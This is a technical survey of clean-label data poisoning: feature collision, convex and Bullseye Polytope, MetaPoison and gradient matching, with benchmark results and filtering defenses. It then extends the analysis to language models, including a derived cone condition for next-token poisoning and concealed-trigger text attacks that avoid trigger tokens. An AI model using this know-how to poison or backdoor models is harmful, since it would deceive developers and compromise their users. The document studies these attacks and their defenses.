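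The experiment used 18 surrogates, from six network designs each trained with three levels of dropout. Six of the eight victims had the same designs as the surrogates but different random starting values. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had designs absent from the surrogates. With frozen features, feature collision on the same surrogates succeeded against at most 50% of the targets for each victim, while convex polytope came close to 50% or exceeded it for most victims. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

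There are reasons to be cautious about these figures, because the victims overfitted their 500 images by design and all the trials used a single pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues also object that the comparison was unfair, because the convex polytope poisons had a hard limit on pixel changes whereas feature collision had only a penalty. They show an extremely noisy convex polytope poison made from a picture of an airplane. So the attack largely removes the traces of the target, but at this pixel limit it can leave noise that an annotator would see.

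The attacker also had the 48,000 images used to train the victims' feature extractors. Zhu and colleagues ran a harder test, where the surrogates and the victims' networks were trained on separate halves of the data. They report that the poisons still transferred, and did so better to high-capacity networks than to small ones. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) repeated this test and found an average success rate of only 20–25% over the eight victims.

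### Applying the condition at several layers

After end-to-end training, the attacker's hull may no longer surround the target. Zhu and colleagues found that poisons crafted on the last layer's features almost always failed. None worked against ResNet50, even though it was one of the surrogates. The poisons succeeded most often against ResNet18, which wasn't a surrogate but which the researchers expected to generalise less well. Their explanation is that all the poisons come from one class, and a network that generalises well can learn to tell that class from the target's despite the altered pixels.

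They then divided each surrogate into blocks by depth and applied the hull condition to the output of every block, not just the last. They argue that this should help because a classifier built on features from an early block generalises worse, so the target is more likely to stray from its own class. Fooling networks cut off at several depths also makes the surrogates more varied.

With 12 surrogates from four designs, this version succeeded against more than 60% of the targets whenever the victim's design was among the four. It worked poorly against GoogLeNet, whose structure differs most from the surrogates'. The attacker therefore no longer needed the victim's exact parameters, but a good guess at its design still helped considerably.

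### Putting the target at the centre

The convex polytope loss falls to zero as soon as the target enters the hull. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that the target therefore tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference in the victim's network can put it outside again. The weights also become uneven early on, because the search gives more weight to poisons already close to the target. The entropy of the weights, a measure of their evenness, settled at about 1.70 bits for five poisons, compared with a maximum of 2.32 for equal weights. That is about as uneven as if three poisons shared the weight equally and the other two had none.

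Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, fixes every weight at $1/k$ and optimises only the images. Apart from a constant factor, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\|f_i(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i(p_j)\right\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

The loss is now zero only when the target lies at the poisons' centre of mass. The inequality for targets near the hull suggests that equal weights also make the attack less sensitive to misclassified poisons. With equal weights, the target's score depends on the plain average of the poisons' scores, so the classifier can misclassify one poison and still give the target the intended class. With uneven weights, a single misclassified poison may affect the target's score much more. In one of Aghakhani and colleagues' tests with five poisons, the retrained models put only about 84% of the poisons in the intended class.

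Equal weights are easy to confuse with feature collision. Zhu and colleagues write that feature collision over several surrogates is the special case of their objective in which every weight is $1/k$. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong. Fixing the weights constrains only the mean of the poisons' features, whereas feature collision pulls each poison towards the target separately. With $\bar f$ for that mean, the two are related by

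$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \|f(p_j)-f(t)\|^2 = \|\bar f - f(t)\|^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_j\|f(p_j)-\bar f\|^2$$

The left side is the feature collision loss divided by $k$. The first term on the right is the Bullseye loss, and the second measures the poisons' spread around their mean. Feature collision penalises that spread, but Bullseye Polytope doesn't. The poisons at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$ have their mean exactly on the target, so their Bullseye loss is 0, while the left side is 4. Zhu and colleagues' broader claim still holds after the correction. Their condition is weaker than feature collision's, since poisons that all collide with the target also have it in their convex hull.

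Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether fixing the weights helps because it centres the target or only because it removes a difficult search. They ran the attack with several other sets of fixed weights, from very uneven to nearly equal. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially against network designs that none of the surrogates used, which supports their explanation that centring the target matters.

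Bullseye Polytope is much faster than convex polytope. Zhu and colleagues expected convex polytope's search for weights to take little computation, because it involves only five numbers per surrogate and doesn't run the networks. But crafting five poisons for one target took about 17 hours on a graphics processor, and the search took about 15 of those hours. Over the full 4,000 rounds with frozen features, convex polytope took 1,002 minutes on average and Bullseye Polytope took 47. With ten poisons and 800 rounds, they took 603 and 7 minutes respectively.

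Fixed weights can't adjust when dropout changes the features, so the loss fluctuates more from round to round. Aghakhani and colleagues reduced the fluctuation by computing each poison's features three times per round, with different neurons switched off each time, and averaging the results. In the end-to-end setting, this version beat convex polytope by an average of 26.75 percentage points over the eight victims, and the version without averaging beat it by 18.25. The averaged version was also 12 times faster than convex polytope, taking 98 minutes instead of 1,180. Neither attack transferred to GoogLeNet.

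With frozen features, the averaged version's advantage was only 7.44 points. That figure is an average over all rounds of the attack, so it partly reflects how quickly Bullseye Polytope converges, not just its final result. The end-to-end comparison stopped after 1,500 rounds to save time, and the slower attack might have narrowed the gap if it had run longer.

### What limits the attack

Bullseye Polytope succeeds more often with more poisons. In 800-round runs with frozen features, its success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the loss generally didn't fall between five and ten poisons, which suggests that the extra poisons didn't surround the target more closely. When the attack failed, it was mainly because the fine-tuning set contained images of the target's own class very close to the target, which kept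 the target correctly classified. Those images often caused a few of the poisons to be classified as that class too. Extra poisons make it more likely that the images near the target carry the intended label.

Allowing larger pixel changes raises the success rate only up to a point. Attacks with five poisons succeeded 4.5% of the time when the limit on pixel changes was 0.01, 33% at 0.03 and 42.5% at 0.1, but only 43.25% at 0.3. An attacker can therefore accept a somewhat lower success rate to make the poisoned images look much cleaner.

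The choice of classes also affects the success rate, but doesn't fully account for it. The version with averaged dropout succeeded 47.25% of the time when the goal was to have frogs classified as ships, and 40.83% of the time over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. It did much worse when the intended class was airplane or deer.

A real attacker may not know which photograph the model will receive. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the target's feature vector with the average feature vector of several photographs of the same car from different angles. With frozen features, using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.56%, without extra poisons.

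Independent tests confirm that Bullseye Polytope is the strongest of the three attacks when the attacker knows the frozen feature extractor. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave all three the same, tighter pixel limit of 8 levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded in 22% of trials, convex polytope in 33% and Bullseye Polytope in 85%. On a second image collection, Tiny ImageNet, feature collision succeeded in 49%, convex polytope in 14% and Bullseye Polytope in 100%, so convex polytope's advantage over feature collision is less certain. In the tests by Han and colleagues where feature collision succeeded in 15–35% of trials, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100%.

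Surrounding the target was originally meant to make the attack work on unknown networks, but it did much worse against them. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' CIFAR-10 trials, each of the three attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against network designs the attacker hadn't seen. Their attacker had a single surrogate network, whereas Zhu and colleagues used 18 and allowed pixel changes about three times as large.

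## Why do both attacks weaken when the whole network is trained, and what replaced them?

Feature collision and convex polytope both assume that the victim's features stay roughly the same as when the attacker crafted the poisons, that the victim's model fits every poison, that the surrogate resembles the victim's network, and that the training set is small enough that few clean images of the target's class lie near the target. End-to-end training makes the features less stable. A victim that trains from scratch starts from random parameters, so its feature extractor doesn't exist when the attacker crafts the poisons, and the network learns its features partly from those poisons.

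### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced both attacks under roughly their original conditions and then changed one condition at a time, running 100 trials for most results. Before these changes, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, using 50 poisons against a small AlexNet-style network that the victim continued to train on all of CIFAR-10. Convex polytope succeeded 88% of the time, using five poisons among 500 images against a ResNet-18 that the attacker knew and whose features stayed frozen.

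Both attacks succeed less often against better feature extractors. When the researchers pretrained the networks with a more common optimiser and with data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), feature collision's success rate fell to 51% and convex polytope's to 12% (19% in the paper's main text). The same changes raised the AlexNet's clean accuracy from 74% to 86%, so the original results probably depended partly on weak features. Against a network design the attacker hadn't used, feature collision fell to 4% and convex polytope to 16%. Flipping the target photograph left to right reduced them to 7% and 40%.

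The size of the training set had a less uniform effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 with 500. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. The strength of an attack therefore can't be judged from the poisoning rate alone. When the researchers pretrained the feature extractor on a different image collection, CIFAR-100, convex polytope did better, succeeding in every trial, whereas feature collision fell to 16%.

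### The standardised benchmark

The same researchers built a benchmark that tests every attack on the same randomly chosen targets and base examples, with the same 8-level limit on pixel changes, against victim models trained with data augmentation. In the frozen-feature test on CIFAR-10, the feature extractor was trained on CIFAR-100, and the attacker poisons 25 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images. In the test where victims are trained from scratch, the attacker uses a ResNet-18 to craft poisons for 500 of the 50,000 training images, and the score is averaged over three network designs. The Tiny ImageNet tests allow 250 poisons.

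The benchmark also includes two backdoor attacks, which add a small patch to the target as a trigger. The clean-label backdoor makes some training images hard to classify, then adds the patch to them. The hidden-trigger backdoor is a version of feature collision in which the poisons collide with patched images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. A trial counts as a success only if the model put the target in the intended class.

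| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen, known network | CIFAR-10, frozen, unseen designs | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, frozen, known network | Tiny ImageNet, frozen, unseen designs | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
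| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

An appendix to the paper gives 16% for feature collision and 24% for convex polytope with frozen features on CIFAR-10, instead of 22% and 33%. Convex polytope has the higher figure in both cases.

On CIFAR-10, training from scratch nearly eliminated every attack except gradient matching. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 44% of trials, which shows that matching features can sometimes work from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 32%, but with only 25 trials and a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, the test doesn't establish which attack is stronger. The attacker's surrogate and the victim's network were both VGG16 in the Tiny ImageNet test, but a shared design can't fully explain the result, because Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 3% of CIFAR-10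 trials when both were ResNet-18s.

More poisons also reversed the ranking of the two older attacks. When the attacker altered 250 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images, every image in the intended class, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials against the known network and convex polytope in 49%. When the attacker used several surrogate networks against a victim with an unseen design, the success rates were 69% and 37%. Surrounding the target, as convex polytope does, seems to help most when there are few poisons.

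### Simulating the victim's training

What the attacker really wants is a set of poisons $X_p$ that makes the target's loss small after training:

$$\min_{X_p}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(X_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, X_c \cup X_p)$$

Here $X_c$ is the clean data, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the target when it is labelled as the intended class. This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. To solve it exactly, the attacker would have to work out how each pixel of each poison affects the final parameters through the whole training run, which takes about 100,000 steps for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

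Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, approximate the problem by simulating only two training steps. Starting from a surrogate's parameters $\theta_0$, with a training step size $\alpha$ and a crafting step size $\beta$, they compute

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1)$$

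$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\,\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

The poisons are part of the training data in both steps, so their pixels influence $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Differentiating through the steps shows how to change those pixels to lower the target's loss two steps later. To support using so few steps, Huang and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the simulation short shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Longer simulations also accumulate numerical error and fit the poisons too closely to one training run.

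Poisons that overfit to one training run are a serious problem because the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting parameters or the order of the images. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single surrogate network failed to steer newly initialised networks. They used 24 surrogates instead, each at a different stage of training, and averaged the target's loss over all of them. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trained for one more pass through the data, and any that finished training restarted from new random parameters. This meant the poisons had to work at any stage of training and from many starting points.

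This was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. It also worked on models that Google's Cloud AutoML service trained without revealing their design. Crafting 500 poisons for a small CIFAR-10 network took about six hours on one graphics processor. Computing time grows with the training set, because every simulated step involves clean data as well as poison.

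### Matching gradients

Gradient matching needs no simulated training. If the attacker could add the target to the training data under the intended label, each step on it would follow the gradient $g_t = \nabla_\theta L(t, \text{intended class})$. The attacker can't do that, but other images can produce a gradient in nearly the same direction. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, craft them as follows:

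1. Take one network already trained on clean data, keep its parameters fixed and compute $g_t$.
2. Choose some training images of the intended class and add small random changes within the pixel limit.
3. Crop, shift or flip each image at random, as the victim's software probably will, and add up the gradients that the images produce under their honest labels. Call the sum $G$.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the mismatch $B$, then clip any change that exceeds the limit.

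They repeat the last two steps 250 times, run the whole procedure from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the smallest mismatch, which is

$$B = 1 - \frac{g_t\cdot G}{\|g_t\|\,\|G\|}$$

$B$ is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. It ignores their lengths because these vary greatly during training, and no poison could match them all.

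A standard inequality explains why direction matters. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $M$ a bound on how quickly the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ can change. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_t\cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 M\|g\|^2$$

If the angle $\varphi$ between $g_t$ and $g$ is less than 90 degrees, the middle term lowers the target's loss. It outweighs the last term whenever $\alpha M < 2\cos\varphi\,\|g_t\|/\|g\|$. The victim then moves the target towards the attacker's intended class while trying only to fit the training data. Geiping and colleagues invert the ratio of lengths in their main proposition but state it correctly in their proof.

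The argument has two gaps. It assumes the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training, but the attacker aligns them in only one network at one moment. Even with perfect alignment, it guarantees only that the target's gradient shrinks to zero, which can happen before the model misclassifies the target. The evidence that alignment lasts through the victim's training is experimental. Geiping and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients while training a ResNet-18. The average alignment stayed positive to the end on poisoned data, but was positive only in the first phase on clean data.

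### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the examples poisoned, using ten targets and retraining eight networks from scratch for each. Against a ResNet-18, gradient matching put the target in the intended class 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5%, Bullseye Polytope 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. Against a plain six-layer network, with larger pixel changes allowed, Bullseye Polytope reached 78.75% and feature collision 52.5%, closer to gradient matching's 86.25%. Whether the older attacks fail when a network is trained from scratch thus depends on the network, and the researchers attributed the attacks' success on the six-layer network to its shallower depth.

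Gradient matching always succeeded when the victim trained without data augmentation. When the victim used random crops and flips that the attacker had not anticipated, success fell to 32.5%. It rose again to 91.25% when the attacker included the same operations while crafting the poisons.

On the standardised benchmark, which has a tighter pixel limit, Geiping and colleagues measured an average success rate of 29.67%, close to the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues found. The rate was only 8% against VGG11, whose design differs considerably from the ResNet-18 used to craft the poisons. Using six surrogates, two of each victim design, raised the VGG11 rate to 35% and the average to 40.67%. The attack no longer depends on fixed features, but it still works better when the attacker guesses the victim's network well.

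Its main advantage is that it takes less computation, because each crafting step uses only the poisoned images and one network, which the attacker can download. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on a graphics processor for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, while their own attack took less than four hours. With 0.05% of the examples poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8 levels, it succeeded for eight of ten targets, each tested on one ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

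At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the attacker alters about half the training images in the intended class, because all the poisons come from that class and an average class makes up 0.1% of ImageNet. That would be difficult for someone who controls a single website. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

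Geiping and colleagues also uploaded ImageNet to Cloud AutoML with 0.1% of the examples poisoned by changes of up to 32 levels. Over five training runs with one target, the intended class was always among the model's five most probable answers but came first only once.

### How the attacks are related

The last layer's gradient connects feature collision to gradient matching. Let $h$ be an image's feature vector and let $p$, which stood for a poison earlier, now be the list of probabilities that the network gives the classes. Class $k$ has the score $z_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$, and the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the image's label is $y$, its loss is

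$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of $L$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the label. Because $w_k$ affects the score through $w_k\cdot h$, the derivative with respect to $w_k$ is the same number times $h$. With the weights $w_k$ as the rows of a matrix $W$, and with $e_y$ as a list that has 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere, this gives

$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,h^\top$$

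Suppose the target has features $h = (1,2)$ and the model gives it $p = (0.9, 0.1)$, a 90% probability of being a fish and 10% of being a dog. The attacker wants the label "dog", so $e_y = (0,1)$ and the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 1.8\\ -0.9 & -1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

With a step size of 0.1, training subtracts $(0.09, 0.18)$ from the fish weights and adds the same to the dog weights. The target's dog score rises by $0.09\times 1 + 0.18\times 2 = 0.45$, and its fish score falls by 0.45. If we ignore the offsets, its probability of being a dog rises from 10% to about 21%.

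Because a feature collision poison also has $h = (1,2)$, the last layer gives it the same scores and therefore the same $p$. The poison's correct label is "dog", so its gradient is exactly the one the attacker wants. Feature collision is gradient matching restricted to the last layer, which is enough when the victim trains only that layer.

Gradients in other layers have a similar form, an error signal multiplied by the layer's input. The first layer's input is the pixels, and the poison's pixels show a dog while the target's show a fish. So two images with identical final features can produce different updates in the early layers, and these updates can separate the poison from the target again. Gradient matching compares the gradients of all layers.

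In a convex polytope attack, only a weighted average of the poisons' features matches the target's, $\sum_j c_j h_j = h_t$. With the same weights, the poisons' last-layer gradients add up to $\sum_j c_j (p_j - e_y)h_j^\top$. If the model gives all the poisons the same probabilities $p$, it must give the target $p$ too, and the sum becomes $(p - e_y)h_t^\top$, the target's own gradient. But ordinary training counts every example equally, so the actual update has this direction only if the $c_j$ are equal. Bullseye Polytope makes them equal, though for a different reason.

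If the probabilities differ, the match can fail badly. Take two poisons with features $(-7,2)$ and $(9,2)$, whose average is the target's $(1,2)$. Suppose the model gives the first poison about a 0.1% probability of being a dog and the second 90%. The first poison then dominates the update, which moves the dog weights in the direction $(-6.1, 2.2)$ and the fish weights in the opposite direction. The target's dog score changes in proportion to $-6.1\times 1 + 2.2\times 2 = -1.7$, so this step pushes the target away from "dog". The convex hull guarantee still holds, because it applies only once the model has put every poison in the intended class.

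MetaPoison is closely related to gradient matching. If it simulated only one small training step, the target's loss afterwards would be about $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_t\cdot g$. The attacker can change only the poisons' share of $g$, so minimising this loss means making the poisons' gradients point along $g_t$. Gradient matching does the same but ignores the gradients' lengths. MetaPoison's second step also accounts for how the first one changed the network, but this takes much more computation.

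### Filters that look at features

Feature collision can be detected because a poison labelled "dog" has features that lie among those of the fish. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this to filter training data. For each image, the filter finds the $k$ nearest images in feature space and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. A poison's nearest images can include other poisons, so $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons to keep them from forming a majority.

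The filter removed 799 of 800 feature collision poisons along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 convex polytope poisons along with 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards. A developer doesn't know how many poisons to expect, and Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of a class. The filter became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others, but duplicating that class's images fixed this. The filter also needs a feature extractor that separates the classes well, and these tests used networks pretrained on clean data.

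Gradient matching doesn't require poisons to lie near the target in feature space. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class and removed the 500 that looked most like outliers. This caught 248 poisons, while random removal would have caught about 200. They had more success with differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that no single example has much influence. But pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

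*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) describes a filter that examines every depth of the network instead of only the last features. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate outputs using their means and variances. The filter records these statistics for each image, averages them over each class and discards any image whose statistics are closer to another class's average than to that of its own class. The reasoning is that a successful poison, whichever method produced it, has to move towards the target's class somewhere in the network.

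They tested the filter with poison equal to 14% of a 500-image fine-tuning set, counting only attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Averaged over four network designs, feature collision still succeeded 2.9% of the time, Bullseye Polytope 4.2% and gradient matching 4.0%, while accuracy hardly changed. With the nearest-neighbour filter, the success rates were 8%, 66% and 48%. That filter generally worked at lower poisoning rates. It may have failed here partly because 14% means 70 poisons, so $k$ should exceed 140, but the recommended range for classes of 50 images is 50 to 100.

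The newer filter needs a well-trained feature extractor before training starts, so it can't protect a model trained from scratch, where gradient matching is most useful. The tests also used standard attacks that no one had adapted to this defence.

### Where the attacks stand in 2026

Feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching now serve mainly as standard tests for defences. Bullseye Polytope has largely replaced convex polytope, and De Gaspari and colleagues call it a strict improvement. In October 2026, Han and colleagues tested their SAGE filter against these three attacks and four backdoors. SAGE compares each training image with a small expert-checked set that includes a few confirmed poisons. On CIFAR-10, against the three attacks, which use no triggers, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at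 most 5% of the time.

The confirmed poisons are hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that alter an image but leave its label unchanged. A supposedly clean reference set can therefore contain poison, and in the same study one poisoned image among 100 was enough to make a detector perform worse than random guessing.

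Researchers are still publishing new image attacks, and at least one uses a trigger. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter part of a public dataset and wants the model to misclassify any image that carries the trigger.

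## Can these methods be used on a language model that learns from text?

Some of the geometry behind the image attacks carries over to text generators, because their last layer is also a linear classifier. It picks the next token based on the text so far, so a 256-token document gives the model 255 labelled examples, one for each token after the first. The hard part is writing text that meets the geometric conditions and keeps meeting them while the whole model trains.

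### From a polytope to a cone

Zhu and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier assigns every poison to one class, it must also assign any target inside the poisons' convex hull to that class. A similar statement holds for next tokens. The argument below adapts their proof and doesn't come from a published attack.

Let $h(c)$ be the feature vector for context $c$, and let $w_v$ be the last layer's weights for token $v$. Many language models have no offsets in this layer, so the score of $v$ is just $w_v\cdot h(c)$. Suppose the trained model gives $v$ the highest score after each of the contexts $c_1,\dots,c_k$, and the target context $t$ has the feature vector $h(t)=\sum_j a_j h(c_j)$, where no $a_j$ is negative and at least one is positive. Then, for any other token $u$,

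$$(w_v-w_u)\cdot h(t)=\sum_j a_j\,(w_v-w_u)\cdot h(c_j) > 0$$

No term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so $v$ also gets the highest score after the target.

The weights $a_j$ don't have to add up to 1. That restriction was necessary for image classifiers because their scores include an offset. Without an offset, the target can lie anywhere in the cone formed by rays from the origin through the convex hull.

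The converse also holds. If $h(t)$ lies outside the cone, Farkas' lemma gives a vector $q$ with $q\cdot h(c_j)\ge 0$ for every $j$ but $q\cdot h(t)<0$. Adding a small multiple of $w_v-w_u$ to $q$ makes its product with every $h(c_j)$ strictly positive and keeps its product with $h(t)$ negative. A last layer in which $w_v-w_u$ equals this new vector would still choose $v$ after all the poisoned contexts but prefer $u$ to $v$ after the target.

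The difference between a cone and a polytope matters because most language models normalise the feature vector just before the last layer. A common method divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which puts every vector on a sphere centred at the origin. It then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. A straight line between two points on the ellipsoid passes through its inside, so no point on the surface is a convex combination of others. The target could therefore lie in the poisons' convex hull only if its feature vector were the same as one of theirs, which would be feature collision.

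For example, two poisoned contexts at $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$ and a target at $(3,4)$ all lie on a circle of radius 5. The target is $0.6\times(5,0)+0.8\times(0,5)$. The weights are positive but add up to 1.4, so the target lies in the cone but outside the hull. If $w_v-w_u=(a,b)$, the score differences are $5a$ and $5b$ for the contexts and $3a+4b$ for the target. When the first two are positive, the third is too.

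The equivalent of Aghakhani and colleagues' Bullseye attack would make the average of the poisons' vectors point in the target's direction.

This guarantee requires the target to lie exactly inside the cone, which, as with the convex hull, will almost never happen. It also requires the model to predict $v$ after every poisoned context. An image classifier fine-tuned on 500 pictures trains on each of them many times and can fit them all, but a language model in pretraining usually trains on a document only once or a few times, so it may not fit every poisoned one.

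### Why text is harder than pixels

An attacker can make a pixel 2% brighter, but there is no equivalent small change to a word. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called its embedding. A gradient can show which direction to move the embedding, but usually no token has the resulting embedding. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, there are about $10^{1201}$ possible texts of 256 tokens, far too many to try.

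Developers rarely train only the last layer of a text generator, so its features also change during training, as they do in an image network trained end to end.

Finally, the attack has to get every token of an answer right. If it gets each token right 90% of the time, given that all the earlier ones were right, it gets a full 20-token answer right only about 12% of the time.

Long answers make gradient matching harder too. The last layer's gradient for a 20-token answer is a sum of 20 single-token gradients, each with its own token and context. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) describes the easy case for GradMM, an earlier method that uses gradient matching to write readable fine-tuning examples, not to attack a model. When the correct answer is one word naming a class, the desired gradient lies in only a few directions, so a handful of synthetic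 examples can reproduce it closely.

### Natural sentences near a target

*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest equivalent of feature collision for text. The attack works on text classifiers built on BERT, a language model that represents a whole sentence as a feature vector instead of continuing it. It isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because it has no trigger and aims at one particular sentence, such as a negative film review that the attacker wants the model to classify as positive.

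The attacker first fine-tunes BERT on clean data and finds the 300 training sentences of the intended class whose feature vectors are closest to the target's. Each serves as a base example. The attacker then looks for word substitutions that bring it closer still:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|h(x')-h(t)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Sim}(x',x)\ge\delta,\quad \text{PPL}(x')\le\epsilon$$

The first condition keeps the new sentence $x'$ similar in meaning to the base example $x$. The second keeps the perplexity of $x'$ low so that it reads naturally. Together they replace the pixel penalty in the original attack.

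Since a gradient step can't turn one word into another, Gan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. They mask each word in turn to see how much it affects the distance to the target, and take up to 60 replacements from BERT's predictions. Starting from variants with one replaced word each, they repeatedly combine pairs of variants, drawing each word at random from one of the two. Variants closer to the target are meant to be chosen more often. In one example, the replacements reduced the distance to the target from 284.5 to 17.8, slightly closer than the nearest clean training sentence, which was at 19.7.

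The researchers ran 300 attempts on each of three datasets and counted a success when the model put the target in the attacker's chosen class. With the smaller version of BERT, 98.0% of attempts succeeded on film reviews, 99.0% on offensive tweets and 92.8% on news topics. The larger version was slightly more vulnerable. About 40 poisons were enough for a success rate near 100% on film reviews. The poisons made up about 0.7% of the training examples for film reviews, 0.4% for offensive tweets and 0.3% for news topics. Three annotators checked the labels of 300 poisons per dataset and judged 99–100% correct.

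These rates are weak evidence about text generators, because Gan and colleagues froze BERT while training on the poison, a setting in which feature collision succeeded every time on images. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each dataset to get a high success rate without losing too much accuracy, but a real victim would choose it for other reasons. Accuracy on clean sentences still fell by 1 to 3.4 percentage points, more than in the image experiments with frozen features.

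The attack still succeeded 88% of the time when a defender translated each input into German and back before classifying it, and 76% of the time when the defender rewrote inputs into a fixed sentence structure. So the new boundary often captured paraphrases of the target sentence as well as the sentence itself.

The substitutions also show that words a computer rates as similar can differ in meaning. In one poisoned news item, "developing" nations became "developed" nations. The topic label was still correct, but the sentence now had a quite different meaning, which would matter much more if the model were learning to generate the text.

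Later work on clean-label text attacks has also concentrated on classifiers. Gupta (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, notes that such attacks often need up to ten times as much poison as attacks that change the labels. Gupta cut the poison needed for a clean-label attack to as little as a fifth by altering sentences of the intended class so that they mislead a model.

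### Poison that never mentions the trigger

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attacked other kinds of models as well as classifiers. They wanted the triggers to be ordinary phrases, such as the name of a film or a phone, that users would enter without knowing they were triggers. A developer who noticed the strange behaviour would probably search the training data for the trigger phrase, so the researchers also required that no poison example contain any token from it.

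Their method resembles MetaPoison but simulates one training step instead of two. It measures $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)$, the loss of the updated parameters $\theta_1$ on sentences that contain the trigger and show the desired behaviour. The gradient of this loss with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of the poison's $i$-th token shows how the token should change. This gradient is second-order because the training step already contains a gradient.

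The attacker still has to choose a real token. For each candidate with embedding $e'$, the predicted change in the loss is

$$(e'-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)$$

Suppose the gradient is $(2,-1)$ and the current token has the embedding $(0.5,0.5)$. A token at $(0.4,0.9)$ should lower the loss by 0.6, and one at $(-1,1)$ should lower it by 3.5. These predictions are based on a linear approximation of the loss, which is reliable only for small moves, and the second token is nearly four times as far from the current one as the first. Wallace and colleagues therefore take the 50 tokens with the largest predicted decreases, compute the actual loss for each and keep the one with the lowest loss. They start from sentences that contain the trigger and continue replacing tokens until none of the trigger's tokens remain.

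They averaged the gradients over several surrogates with different random starting values and amounts of training, then tested the poisons on newly trained models of the same design. The table compares the hidden-trigger poison with poison that openly includes the trigger phrase.

| Task | Clean training data | How success was counted | Trigger hidden | Trigger visible |
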